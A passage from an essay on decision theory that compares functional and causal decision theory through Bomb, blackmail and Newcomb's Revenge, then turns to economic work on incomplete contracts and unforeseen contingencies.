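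Schwarz's review describes a man who knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having the child.

Would the great commitment tell him to do the same? If only causal effects count, no promise of his could have affected his father, so he should stay childless. If he treats his father's choice as varying with his own, as FDT does on Schwarz's reading, he should have the child. So the promise gives FDT's advice only to someone who has already adopted FDT's account of what depends on what. (One commenter called the case impossible, because the father's existence would have had to depend on the choice in the same way, and so on back through the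 generations. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.)

### Promising by resolving

Schmied thinks one can make the great commitment just by resolving to. People tell themselves in the evening to get up early, and this makes them do it even if they don't feel like it. Brains are physical systems, and thinking can change what they will do later. But such resolutions often fail even though getting up early is a small sacrifice, which is why people leave alarm clocks in hallways.

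Meacham explains why willpower can't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If the agent plans to do what the theory would have recommended anyway, willpower adds nothing. If it plans something else and carries it out, it doesn't always follow the theory. A resolution to keep the great commitment can therefore work only by turning the person into an agent that doesn't always follow standard decision theory.

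An outside mechanism for enforcing the great commitment would be hard to arrange. A lawyer can hold a deposit that someone forfeits by taking both boxes, but here the lawyer would have to work out, for every situation that came up, what it would have been good to promise.

Schmied describes the change in the person as an attachment to their past self so strong that they would hate themselves for betraying it. Schwarz suggests a similar device that needs no new theory: give a causal agent enough pride, and it will prefer being ruined along with its blackmailer to submitting. CDT then recommends refusing, because the agent cares about more than money. If the great commitment works like this, keeping it needn't be irrational. But it will hold only up to a point. The hitchhiker pays if betraying their past self would feel worse than losing $1,000, and a greater sacrifice would require a stronger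 attachment.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, the sacrifice is about as great as it could be. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, which will burn the agent slowly to death if they take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. Her failure rate is one in 10²⁴. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face a predictor again. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left.

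The story leaves open what the simulation saw. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that a simulation that saw an empty left box would have taken it, so an agent who sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. In that case, an updateless agent would take Right like everyone else. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent might be the simulation, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends taking Left on this ground. As in counterfactual mugging, this defence fails if the predictor didn't simulate anyone, but a commenter pointed out that FDT would apparently still recommend Left.

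The note creates another problem. If the predictor always left a note truthfully reporting her prediction, an agent could do the opposite and prove her wrong every time.

Schmied's variant, Bomb*, avoids these problems. It has no note and no stated simulation, and both boxes are transparent. Omega predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and put one there only if it predicted that the agent would take Right. Right holds a glitter bomb, which will cover the agent and the living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up.

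### The sum before the forecast

Let D be how bad the death is and c the cost of taking Right, measured in the same units. An agent who finds Left empty will take it for free, so the two policies differ only in what the agent does on seeing a bomb.

| On seeing the bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, so no loss | The agent burns to death, losing D | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
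| Take Right | The bomb is there, so the agent loses c | Left is empty, so no loss | c × (1 − 10⁻²⁴) |

The policy of taking Left is better if D is less than (10²⁴ − 1) × c. So the promise requires the agent to take the box with the visible bomb unless death is at least about 10²⁴ times as bad as taking Right. In MacAskill's version, death would have to be as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. In Schmied's version, if the cleaning takes three hours, death would have to be as bad as cleaning for about 25 billion times the age of the universe.

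Some people believe that no amount of cleaning could be as bad as a death. The promise requires them to take Right, because for them no multiple of c is large enough. Schmied's narrator wishes to believe this but admits to never having done so. Few people live as though they believe it, since most people will drive to the shops to save themselves a walk, at a risk of death far greater than one in 10²⁴.

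The result depends on the agent having been almost certain that the story was true. Suppose death is as bad as losing $10 million and Right costs $100. A policy of taking Left is then worthwhile only if it carries less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a bomb. Before seeing any boxes, a sensible person might well have assigned a higher probability to a maniac planting bombs without predicting anything. Given that prior, keeping the promise means taking Right. Schmied agrees that anyone who met such a scene in real life should rethink their assumptions and wonder whether they had gone mad. Bomb shows what the promise requires of someone who has no such doubts, and nobody has ever been in that position.

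### An exception the agent would have made

Many people would have written in an exception for Bomb if they had heard of it before promising. One reader of Schmied's post reported that part of their mind started trying to make the commitment while another part was screaming that doing so without thinking it through would be extremely stupid. Does the promise still bind someone who would have excluded the case?

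The answer depends on how the promise is worded. A promise to do whatever one *would have* promised includes the exception, because this person would never have promised to burn. Schmied's promise is to do whatever it would have been *good* to promise, and by the calculation above, the exception is bad. Omega would foresee the agent using it and put the bomb in Left, so the agent would almost certainly spend hours cleaning to avoid a risk of one in 10²⁴. Under Schmied's promise, an agent whose values and prior favour Left has therefore promised to take Left, however much they would have protested.

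In practice the promise may be easier to escape. Schmied deliberately leaves its content vague, for later research to fill in, and a frightened person will be tempted to decide that it never covered bombs. Omega would foresee that as well, so a promise that people can reinterpret under pressure is no more useful against an accurate predictor than one that states the exception explicitly.

### MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections

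MacAskill argues against taking Left using a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the highest utility. Taking Right costs $100 and leads to a happy life, while taking Left leads to an agonising death. MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and that FDT's advice to take Left is much more implausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

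Stuart Armstrong replied that Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs by paying the driver, since the hitchhiker is already safe and paying means a certain loss of $1,000. Anyone who would pay must therefore reject the principle or find an exception to it. This is a good reply to people who would pay, but a defender of the principle can refuse to pay. Bomb may also move people more than the hitchhiker case because the sacrifice is much larger.

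Another LessWrong user, Vaniver, compared MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed, when one should judge them by what they knew as they boarded. But unlike the passengers, who didn't know the plane would crash, the agent in Bomb knows about the bomb before choosing. Demski's comparison to a gambler who complains about long odds after losing has the same weakness, because the gambler can't take the bet back, while the agent can still take Right.

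Demski also defended the underlying standard of judging a policy by the probabilities that define the problem. Demski argued that someone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. Any procedure that puts agents in front of Omega's boxes will very rarely show a bomb to those who would take Left.

MacAskill thinks that this standard gives absurd results even in everyday choices. Suppose someone used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and likes hummus better. Judged by their prior, they should choose avocado. Demski answered that the standard ranks policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado" even by the old probabilities. This resolves the sandwich case but not Bomb, where the best policy by the prior does require the agent to act against what they now know.

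Schwarz objects to FDT with a lower-stakes example. A blackmailer who predicts people extremely reliably, though not infallibly, threatens to reveal something that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, you should refuse because people who refuse rarely receive such threats, but you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

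A commenter pointed out that if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes, FDT does recommend paying a small demand. If ruin would cost $100,000, for example, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than about one refuser in 100,000 gets a threat anyway. Schwarz answered that some blackmailers will make few enough mistakes that FDT still recommends refusing. This is right, so FDT's recommendation depends on the blackmailer's error rate as well as on the sizes of the payment and the harm.

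Schwarz admits that the example isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Success isn't a neutral standard either. In the long run, selfish FDT agents may well do better than selfish causal agents, because they face less blackmail. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and by that test causal agents generally do better. The two tests favor opposite theories in Bomb, because FDT agents almost always save the $100, but every one who sees the bomb dies.

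### Making the promise and keeping it

Much of the quarrel becomes clearer if one asks separately whether it is rational to make the promise and whether it is rational to keep it. MacAskill recommends something like this. His "global" version of CDT evaluates acts, rules and characters, each by its own effects. On this view, it can be right to refuse to pay the driver and also right to be the sort of person who pays. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational, not what kind of agent to be.

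In Bomb, even the case for making the promise depends on when it is made. A causal agent sees no benefit in promising after the forecast, and Omega, who made the forecast, is long dead. So Schmied's advice to academic philosophers, to make the promise and keep their own theory, won't lead all of them to take the left box.

Suppose the agent made the promise in time and now sees the bomb. The promise could have benefited the agent only if the box was empty. Nobody is left to punish the agent for breaking the promise or to think worse of them, and no later predictor will take the breach into account. If the promise has turned the agent into what Schwarz calls an automaton, the agent has no decision to make. Otherwise, the only reasons to keep it are the attachment that Schmied describes and a theory, such as UDT or FDT, on which the agent should still judge from the prior. The attachment would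 have to be stronger than the fear of burning to death, and an agent who accepts such a theory didn't need the promise.

Seeing the bomb is also strong evidence that the agent is about to break the promise. Suppose the agent had been 99.9999% sure of keeping it. Someone who will keep it sees a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, while someone who will break it sees one almost every time. After the agent sees the bomb, the odds are about a billion billion to one that they will take Right. Schmied's narrator is bewildered that Omega predicted this, lunges for Right, stops with a hand inches away, and then takes Left. Almost everyone else who saw the bomb would take Right, because the promise had never bound them.

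In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Dai discussed the unbound person, who cares about themselves and not about any simulated copy. Another commenter suggested that even this person would have wanted to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes, so their only problem is that they failed to do it. Dai agreed, but thought the person could still say that they made no binding commitment and that, given what they care about, it is rational for them to take Right. Dai didn't know how to answer this without showing that such selfish values are wrong. The great commitment doesn't answer it either, because this person never made that commitment.

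## Newcomb's Revenge and the price of a fixed disposition

The agent in Bomb is in danger only because a predictor made a mistake. But a disposition, or standing tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, can leave an agent worse off even when every predictor is right, because someone may reward or punish it in a different kind of situation. Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's case against one-boxers, illustrates this and challenges philosophers who judge an agent's dispositions first and its acts afterwards.

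### Judging dispositions instead of acts

David Gauthier proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Under this test, a disposition is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect its choices to bring at least as much utility as the choices it would make with any other disposition. Gauthier later illustrated the idea with David Hume's example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both do better if they harvest together, but once the first farmer's crops are in, that farmer gains nothing more by helping the neighbour. If the neighbour can foresee that the first farmer won't help, each harvests alone. A disposition to return favours therefore passes the test, and Gauthier concluded that returning this favour is rational too.

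Derek Parfit rejected that last step with a story about a desert island, which Greene (2013) retells in *Rationality and Success*. One islander has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses them to make the other islander work. The victim escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats, a change the bomber can detect. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit calls ignoring this threat "rationally irrational", because the act is irrational but comes from a disposition it was rational to acquire. Greene answers that such verdicts are most persuasive when people imagine one frightening moment, and less persuasive to someone designing a robot whose code anyone can read.

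Gauthier's advice to an agent that encounters Newcomb's problem unexpectedly depends on when the agent's plan is judged. As Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories*, a plan to take one box is best if judged before the forecast, and a plan to take both is best if judged afterwards, but Gauthier never said which moment counts. Under Edward McClennen's theory, agents should stick to the plans they have actually resolved on, judged from when they made the resolution. An agent with no warning has made no resolution, so under this theory it takes both boxes.

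In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to argue that even causal decision theorists should take one box. In the puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, it seems you can't sincerely intend to. Spohn's solution is to decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. Your decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking.

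Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the forecast and the act, one-boxing is best by ordinary causal reasoning. An agent that first hears of the boxes while standing in front of them seems to decide too late to cause the forecast. Spohn suggests that this agent was committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and discovers this by deliberating. The commitment is like people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they hold before anyone asks them about it.

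Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the account, and I think it is. A lifelong two-boxer who introspects may equally discover a commitment to take both boxes. Spohn can call that person irrational but can't tell them how to get the million now.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's version. He judges dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the agent's visit to the predictor. An agent taken by surprise should therefore take one box, even if it never resolved to. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases don't strongly favor either this theory or CDT. He argues for the disposition-based theory on the grounds that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality.

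Greene calls theories like these "success-first" because their results justify them. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who has to choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it can't causally affect, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory, agents whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1 million, and the others tend to get $1,000. On this view, two-boxers and one-boxers disagree about which experiment measures rationality.

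In the 2013 dissertation, Greene proposes inceptive maximisation, under which an agent should do whatever belongs to the plan that would have been best "at the beginning". Greene prefers to read this as the beginning of everything. The agent needn't have made the plan. It can ask on the spot which plan would have been best if it had imagined its present situation back then. An agent with no warning therefore takes one box, whether the boxes are closed or transparent.

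Greene chooses such an early date because there may be more than one predictor. Suppose a psychologist pays $1,000,000 to people she predicts will refuse an offer of $1,000, and an earlier psychologist has already paid $1,000,000,000 to people he predicted would accept it. Each is right 90% of the time. Someone who judges plans from a point between the two predictions will plan to refuse. From a point before both, accepting is worth about $900 million and refusing about $101 million. A disposition to refuse the $1,000 is therefore good only if no larger reward depends on accepting it.

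### A demon that pays two-boxers

Schwarz argues that a one-boxing disposition can make a difference outside Newcomb problems, so the fact that one-boxers do better in those problems doesn't show that the disposition is worth having. In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again finds $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either the closed box or both. This time, a demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the *ordinary* Newcomb problem. The demon put $1 million in the closed box if the agent would take both boxes there, and left it empty if the agent would take only one.

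Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, since the demon doesn't care what they do now. If the demon and the ordinary predictor are both always right, the winnings are as follows.

| Disposition in the ordinary problem | Winnings in the ordinary problem | Winnings in Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose the agent will face exactly one of these problems, and let q be the chance that it is the ordinary one. The two dispositions are then worth:

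> Take one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

> Take both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000

The one-boxing disposition is better only if q × $999,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000,000, so q must be above about 50.025%. At even odds, the two-boxing disposition is ahead by $500.

The break-even point barely moves if both predictors are right 99% of the time. It moves much further if the demon is much less accurate than the ordinary predictor, which is plausible, since the demon has to work out what the agent would do in a problem the agent isn't facing. If the demon were right only 60% of the time and the ordinary predictor 99%, one-boxing would be the better disposition whenever q was above about 17%.

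If the agent may well face neither problem, the choice of disposition depends on how likely each problem is relative to the other. John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, says that Newcomb's problem has a trivial solution. If the chance that the predictor exists is one in ten, a disposition to take one box is worth 0.1 × $999,000 = $99,900, so one should cultivate it. This calculation leaves out the demon, but if the agent also had a one in ten chance of meeting it, the disposition would have an expected cost of $100,000 there and an expected net loss of $100.

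Schwarz thinks that Revenge is no more far-fetched than the original problem, and that without more information about the world we can't say which disposition would do better. This is a problem for anyone who recommends a general disposition as protection against surprises. The essay *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* considers an AI that expects to face some Newcomb-like problem but doesn't know its exact form. It would have to modify itself into an agent whose disposition generally earns high rewards in such problems. That is good advice, but the AI can follow it only if it knows which problems are likely, and an agent without foresight doesn't know this.

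An agent can't avoid the difficulty by having no disposition, either. A causal agent that has never thought about predictors would still take both boxes in the ordinary problem, so the demon will give it the million. Newcomb's Revenge doesn't refute the argument from missing commitments, but it shows that having no commitment can also pay. A causal agent that never committed to one-boxing leaves with $1,001,000, while an agent that would one-box even without a commitment leaves with $1,000.

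In Greene's dissertation, one decision theory weakly dominates another "in operation" if its followers tend to do better in some environments and never do worse. Such dominance would settle the matter, but neither disposition in the table dominates the other in this way. In 2018 Greene suspected that no decision theory gets the best results in every suitable test.

### Whether the demon is unfair

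Defenders of FDT could object that the demon is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed the game that favors alphabetical decision theory on the grounds that it rewards people for how they reach their decisions. Greene similarly holds that only "theory-extensional" problems, whose rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, are suitable tests. We learn nothing about how good CDT is from a demon who kills everyone who follows it, just as we learn nothing about a flu drug by poisoning all the patients who take it.

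Revenge passes this test because the demon gives a million to anyone who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem, whether they follow CDT, are greedy or have misread the rules. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original, which also rewards a disposition by giving a million to people disposed to one-box.

Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent will do in the problem it faces, whereas the demon responds to what the agent would do in a different problem, which may never arise. A defender could therefore argue that a problem is fair only if its rewards depend on the agent's choice in that problem.

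This narrower definition excludes Revenge, but it may also exclude counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent for what it would have done on tails, and the agent makes no choice. The natural reply is that heads and tails belong to one game, which includes the choice on tails. But someone could also toss a coin to decide whether the agent faces the ordinary problem or Revenge, and call that one game too. A defender who uses counterfactual mugging as evidence for policy selection will find it hard to rule out this combined game. A defender who gives up the mugging and defends only one-boxing in Newcomb's problem can rule it out more easily.

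*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions, decision theory starts to become game theory. If that is right, calling the demon unfair is a bit like complaining that a poker opponent bluffs. A player needs to know how often they will meet such opponents.

### People who are trusted for their character

A commenter on Schwarz's post says that we face ordinary problems all the time and problems like the demon's much less often. People constantly decide whether to make themselves vulnerable to someone, or give them power, based on how they judge that person's character. The trusted person could then gain a little more by abusing the trust, as the hitchhiker could by not paying the driver. Being trustworthy benefits people in such cases, and few others try to punish it.

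This is probably true of most people's lives, and it supplies the kind of information that Schwarz said was missing. One reason to expect it is that the driver gains $1,000 by rescuing someone who will pay, whereas the demon gains nothing by enriching two-boxers. But there are exceptions, such as a circle of corrupt officials who may share their takings only with colleagues who would break a promise if they gained by it. Newcomb's predictor also gains nothing by giving away a million, so the argument supports paying the driver more than it supports expecting to meet such a predictor.

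A commenter on the post questions how much of this supports FDT, since Newcomb-like problems may be common only if people care solely about things like money or pleasure. A causal agent who also cares about integrity will pay the driver anyway, and the driver will foresee this. The benefits of being trusted are a reason to be trustworthy, but they favour a new decision theory only for agents who don't already care about keeping their word.

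Anyone who gives this reply also has to accept that one-boxing is a good disposition because of how people happen to behave. In a place where demons outnumbered drivers, the same argument would recommend the opposite disposition. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a LessWrong user called AdamBell for the claim that one should ask which decision theory would lead to the greatest payoff. This claim is left with little support, because the answer would differ from place to place.

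### One policy for both problems

Another commenter asked whether a follower of FDT would want to bind themselves to take one box in the ordinary problem and both in Revenge. The reply, presumably from Schwarz, was that everyone would take both boxes in Revenge, but people committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem would still get only $1,000 in Revenge.

An agent can't win both millions under any policy, because the predictor and the demon reward opposite answers to the same question. An agent certain to face each problem once would make $1,001,000 in total as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer.

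Given a prior, an updateless agent can still choose the better of these policies, as it could in the case where No-mega rewards people for refusing Omega. But if its prior makes Revenge more likely than the ordinary problem, it will take both boxes in the ordinary problem, even when it knows it is facing that problem, and leave with $1,000. An evidential agent would use that knowledge, take one box and get the million. The updateless agent can't ignore Revenge after learning which problem it is in, for the same reason that it couldn't ignore No-mega. So a defender who relies on policies can't simply claim that updateless agents take one box, because whether they do depends on the prior.

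Greene tries to show that no demon can make inceptive maximisers lose by punishing what they do or would do. Suppose a demon plans to strike down farmers who return favours. Inceptive maximisers know about the plan, so they take the punishment into account and stop returning favours. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's Revenge if the demon was known all along to the agent, who could then adopt whichever disposition was worth more.

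Precommitment doesn't work for an agent that has never heard of the demon. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, such an agent would ask which plan would have been best for the situation in front of it, and take one box. The demon has already detected this disposition and left the box empty. When the agent learns the rules of Revenge, it can see that a disposition to two-box would have been better, but adopting one now won't fill the box.

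Greene accepts this limit. A decision theory should get good results in the world the agent believes it is in. An agent that loses to an unsuspected demon is therefore unlucky, and its theory isn't at fault, just as a flu treatment isn't at fault when it fails to cure people who only think they have flu. This protects inceptive maximisation from the counterexample, but it also means Greene's link between rationality and success holds only for agents who already have accurate beliefs about which predictors they may meet.

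## Contracts that cannot describe the future

An agent that has never heard of the demon can't plan for it, and people who sign contracts face a similar problem. A firm that orders a machine for delivery in five years can't list everything that might happen before then. Economists have argued for decades about how much this matters, and some have concluded that it often needn't matter.

In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) calls a contract incomplete if it depends less fully on how the future turns out than the parties would like. The economic literature gives three main reasons why contracts are incomplete: a court may be unable to check some of the facts, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe some events, and writing down the events they do foresee may cost too much.

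Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 paper centers on production decisions that are "prohibitively difficult to think about and describe unambiguously in advance". Two firms facing such decisions can't agree on what to produce in every case, but they can agree on who will decide. Economists have used this idea to explain ownership, which gives one party the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

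### A contract written in payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, pointed out a tension in this explanation. The models assume that the parties can't describe future events but do forecast their payoffs when choosing investments. Parties who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

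The simplest version comes from one of their footnotes, with numbers added here. A theatre will need a new stage machine next year, but neither the theatre nor its engineer can yet say what kind. They know that the right machine will be worth $100,000 to the theatre and cost $60,000 to build, and that any other machine will be worth nothing. They agree that next year the engineer will describe a machine, and the theatre will either accept it and pay $99,000 or refuse it and pay nothing. The engineer can make money only by describing the right machine, and the theatre gains $1,000 by accepting it. If the engineer also pays the theatre $19,000 on signing, each ends up $20,000 better off.

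This contract works because everyone knows in advance what the right machine will be worth. Suppose instead that the engineer can spend $10,000 on research that gives an even chance of a machine worth $100,000. Otherwise the machine will be worth $70,000. Either machine costs $40,000 to build. The research is worthwhile because it adds $15,000 to the expected value, more than the $10,000 spent. But a fixed price low enough for the theatre always to accept would give the engineer no reason to do the research, and at a fixed price of $99,000 the theatre would not buy the $70,000 machine, even though it is still worth building.

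The price should therefore rise with the value, for example by always being $20,000 below it. Both parties will know the value next year, but a court won't, and the theatre would like to report $70,000 whatever the truth is. Maskin describes a procedure that removes this temptation. A simplified version would go as follows:

1. The theatre reports the value of the machine.
2. If the engineer accepts the report, the theatre buys the machine for $20,000 less than the reported value.
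3. If the engineer challenges a report of $70,000, the theatre pays the engineer a fine of $500,000. It then chooses between buying the machine for $85,000 and not buying it.
4. If the theatre buys, the challenge has succeeded. If it doesn't, the challenge has failed, and the engineer pays $1,000,000 to a third party.

A theatre that lied about a $100,000 machine will buy it at step 3 because it gains $15,000, and this exposes the lie. A theatre that told the truth about a $70,000 machine would lose $15,000 by buying, so it declines. The engineer therefore challenges only false reports, and the theatre, expecting this, reports truthfully. Neither pays a fine, and the engineer does the research.

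Maskin and Tirole extend this method to cases where the parties can't say in advance what sorts of action will be available. Their contract refers to the unknown actions by number. For example, it might require the parties to carry out option 2 if they turn out to have three options with certain payoffs. One party later announces which actions are possible, what each is worth to both parties and which number stands for which action. The other party can challenge any part of this announcement, for example by pointing to a possible action that it omits.

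The full announcement could be very long, but the parties can usually avoid it. One proposes a single action, and the other accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Both know how the procedure would end, so the first party proposes something close to that result and the second accepts.

### What the result assumes

Maskin and Tirole prove that such a procedure can give the parties the same expected payoffs as a contract that described every event. Apart from some technical conditions on payments, they assume the following:

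- The parties agree on the probabilities of their possible payoffs, and on how their investments affect those probabilities.
- Both parties know all the relevant facts by the time they carry out the contract, including each other's payoffs.
- A court can check afterwards whether a given action is possible, though it needn't know what the action is worth to anyone.
- The parties can describe some fallback in advance, such as not trading, which both like less than the outcome they are aiming for.
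- No other outcome would be better for one party without being worse for the other.
- The contract treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect what the parties now want. Maskin and Tirole call this welfare-neutrality.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate.

They also assume that both parties reason correctly about what the other will do at every stage.

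One of their examples shows why welfare-neutrality matters. A worker makes a widget that may turn out well or badly. Hard work improves the odds and also makes the widget blue, while a lazy worker's widget is red. Nobody cares about the colour. If the parties could foresee the colours, they would make the worker's pay depend on colour alone, so that a hard worker would run no risk. If they couldn't, no later procedure could make pay depend on colour, because by then the colour would make no difference to what either of them wanted. Pay would have to depend on quality, so even a hard worker could lose out through bad luck.

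Renegotiation would undermine the theatre's contract. Suppose the theatre has lied and the engineer has challenged it. If the theatre then declines to buy, the engineer owes a third party $1,000,000, so the theatre and the engineer would both rather cancel that clause and share the money. A theatre that expects to get half will decline, because $500,000 is far more than the $15,000 it would gain by buying. The challenge then fails even though it was justified.

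Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational parties would have to accept this. The parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either party collect a large penalty from the other by revealing a second, secret agreement, so each would have a reason to inform on the other.

They also show that the parties can often allow renegotiation if they dislike risk and there is no limit on what they can pay each other. In Maskin's version, when an engineer's challenge fails, a computer immediately decides at random whether the engineer pays the theatre a huge sum or receives the same sum from it, and no third party is paid. The average payment is zero, so a theatre that doesn't mind risk has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. The engineer does mind risk, so won't make a false challenge. If both parties dislike risk, the random payment deters both of them.

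Nobody writes contracts like these, and Maskin and Tirole don't recommend them. They argue that being unable to describe events doesn't by itself explain why real contracts are so simple, and that a better explanation probably has to involve limits on people's reasoning. Their argument assumes that people can forecast their payoffs, which Maskin concedes may be too much to expect. This assumption matters most for an agent without foresight.

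### Events that no clause can capture

In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court declined to define hard-core pornography, but said "I know it when I see it." Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Events*, compare this to academic tenure. A committee can usually tell whether a candidate deserves tenure, but Al-Najjar and his coauthors know of no research department that has written a complete rule for it. A rule that requires some number of papers in top journals is easy to state but gets many cases wrong.

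In their model, each possible state of the world has an endless list of features, each either present or absent, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. Two people want to insure each other. If an event Z occurs, which has a probability of one half, the first has $100 and the second has nothing. Otherwise the second has the $100 and the first has nothing. Both dislike risk, so they would like to agree that whoever has the $100 will give the other $50.

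But Z depends so finely on the features that no finite set of them helps to predict it. Suppose a clause required the first person to pay $50 if May is wet and wheat is expensive. Whenever the clause applied, there would still be an even chance that the first person was the one with nothing. Every such clause only adds risk, so they do best to write no contract, even though both know exactly how likely Z is and what it would mean for them.

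This result depends on an unusual kind of probability. The possible states form an endless sequence, and the probability of an event is the proportion of the sequence in which it occurs. Each single state therefore has probability zero, even though together they have probability one, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that the result requires this departure, because under the standard theory a finite description can approximate any event built up from the features as closely as one likes. A long enough contract would then be almost as good as the ideal one, although it might be too long for anyone to write.

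The two people in this example would have no problem if their contract could say that whoever turns out to have the money must share it. That would be a contract about payoffs, and they would need a procedure to establish who has the money. Al-Najjar and colleagues regard the debate about such procedures as separate from their work, and say that the right procedure may be the parties' only hope. Their model shows how much can depend on a later procedure when descriptions are useless, so it doesn't refute Maskin and Tirole.

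### Indescribable and unconceived events

The theatre can't describe next year's machine but knows what it will be worth. This differs from never having thought of a possibility. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, loosely define unforeseen contingencies as possibilities that an agent doesn't think about when making a decision.

Failing to think of an event isn't the same as giving it zero probability. Dekel and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by telling someone that the event might or might not happen. This conveys no information, so it shouldn't affect someone who has considered the event and ruled it out, but it can change the decision of someone who had never thought of it. They also give the example of a basketball fan who knows they don't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. If the fan has never thought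 that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, they don't know whether it will, and they aren't aware of not knowing.

People can fail to foresee an event that they are able to imagine. Dekel and colleagues think that people drawing up a contract could typically include the events they overlook if they took enough time. These people are more like a shopkeeper who could have thought of blackmail but didn't than a merchant in 1700 who had no concept of a computer file.

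Overlooking an event does no harm if the agent can still forecast the payoffs. A commuter who knows how long each route usually takes needn't think of every possible cause of delay. But another of their examples shows how an overlooked event can spoil the forecast. Someone can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, with these payoffs:

| | Umbrella | Save | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
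| Rain, no revolution in Haiti | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| No rain, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rain, revolution | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| No rain, revolution | 6 | 8 | −100 |

An investor who thinks only about the weather may assume there will be no revolution, and so expect 10 from investing. If the chance of rain is 50%, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average, so investing looks better. But if the chance of a revolution is 5%, investing is worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the umbrella is better. A contract written in payoffs wouldn't help this investor, because they wouldn't list the possible loss of 100.

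Dekel and colleagues think it is unreasonable to assume that people forecast payoffs correctly when contingencies are truly unforeseen. They also doubt that dropping this assumption alone would lead to interesting results about contracts.

### Committing to a property of the outcome

In more recent work, people can learn of new possibilities while they are carrying out the agreement. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) consider a buyer who wants something complicated built and hasn't thought of everything that could affect the cost. The buyer can't promise a particular outcome for each case but can promise that the outcome will be efficient, meaning that it produces the greatest total benefit, judged by everything the participants have thought of by the end. A court could check afterwards whether the buyer kept this promise.

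Suppose the site is near a railway station, and one builder knows that digging there may turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The builders first report their costs as they understand them. A mediator then tells everyone which possibilities appear in the reports, and the builders can revise their reports to account for the bomb. This continues until nobody wants to add anything. The builder with the lowest bid gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. A builder also receives a reward if they alone were the first to raise everything the group ended up considering.

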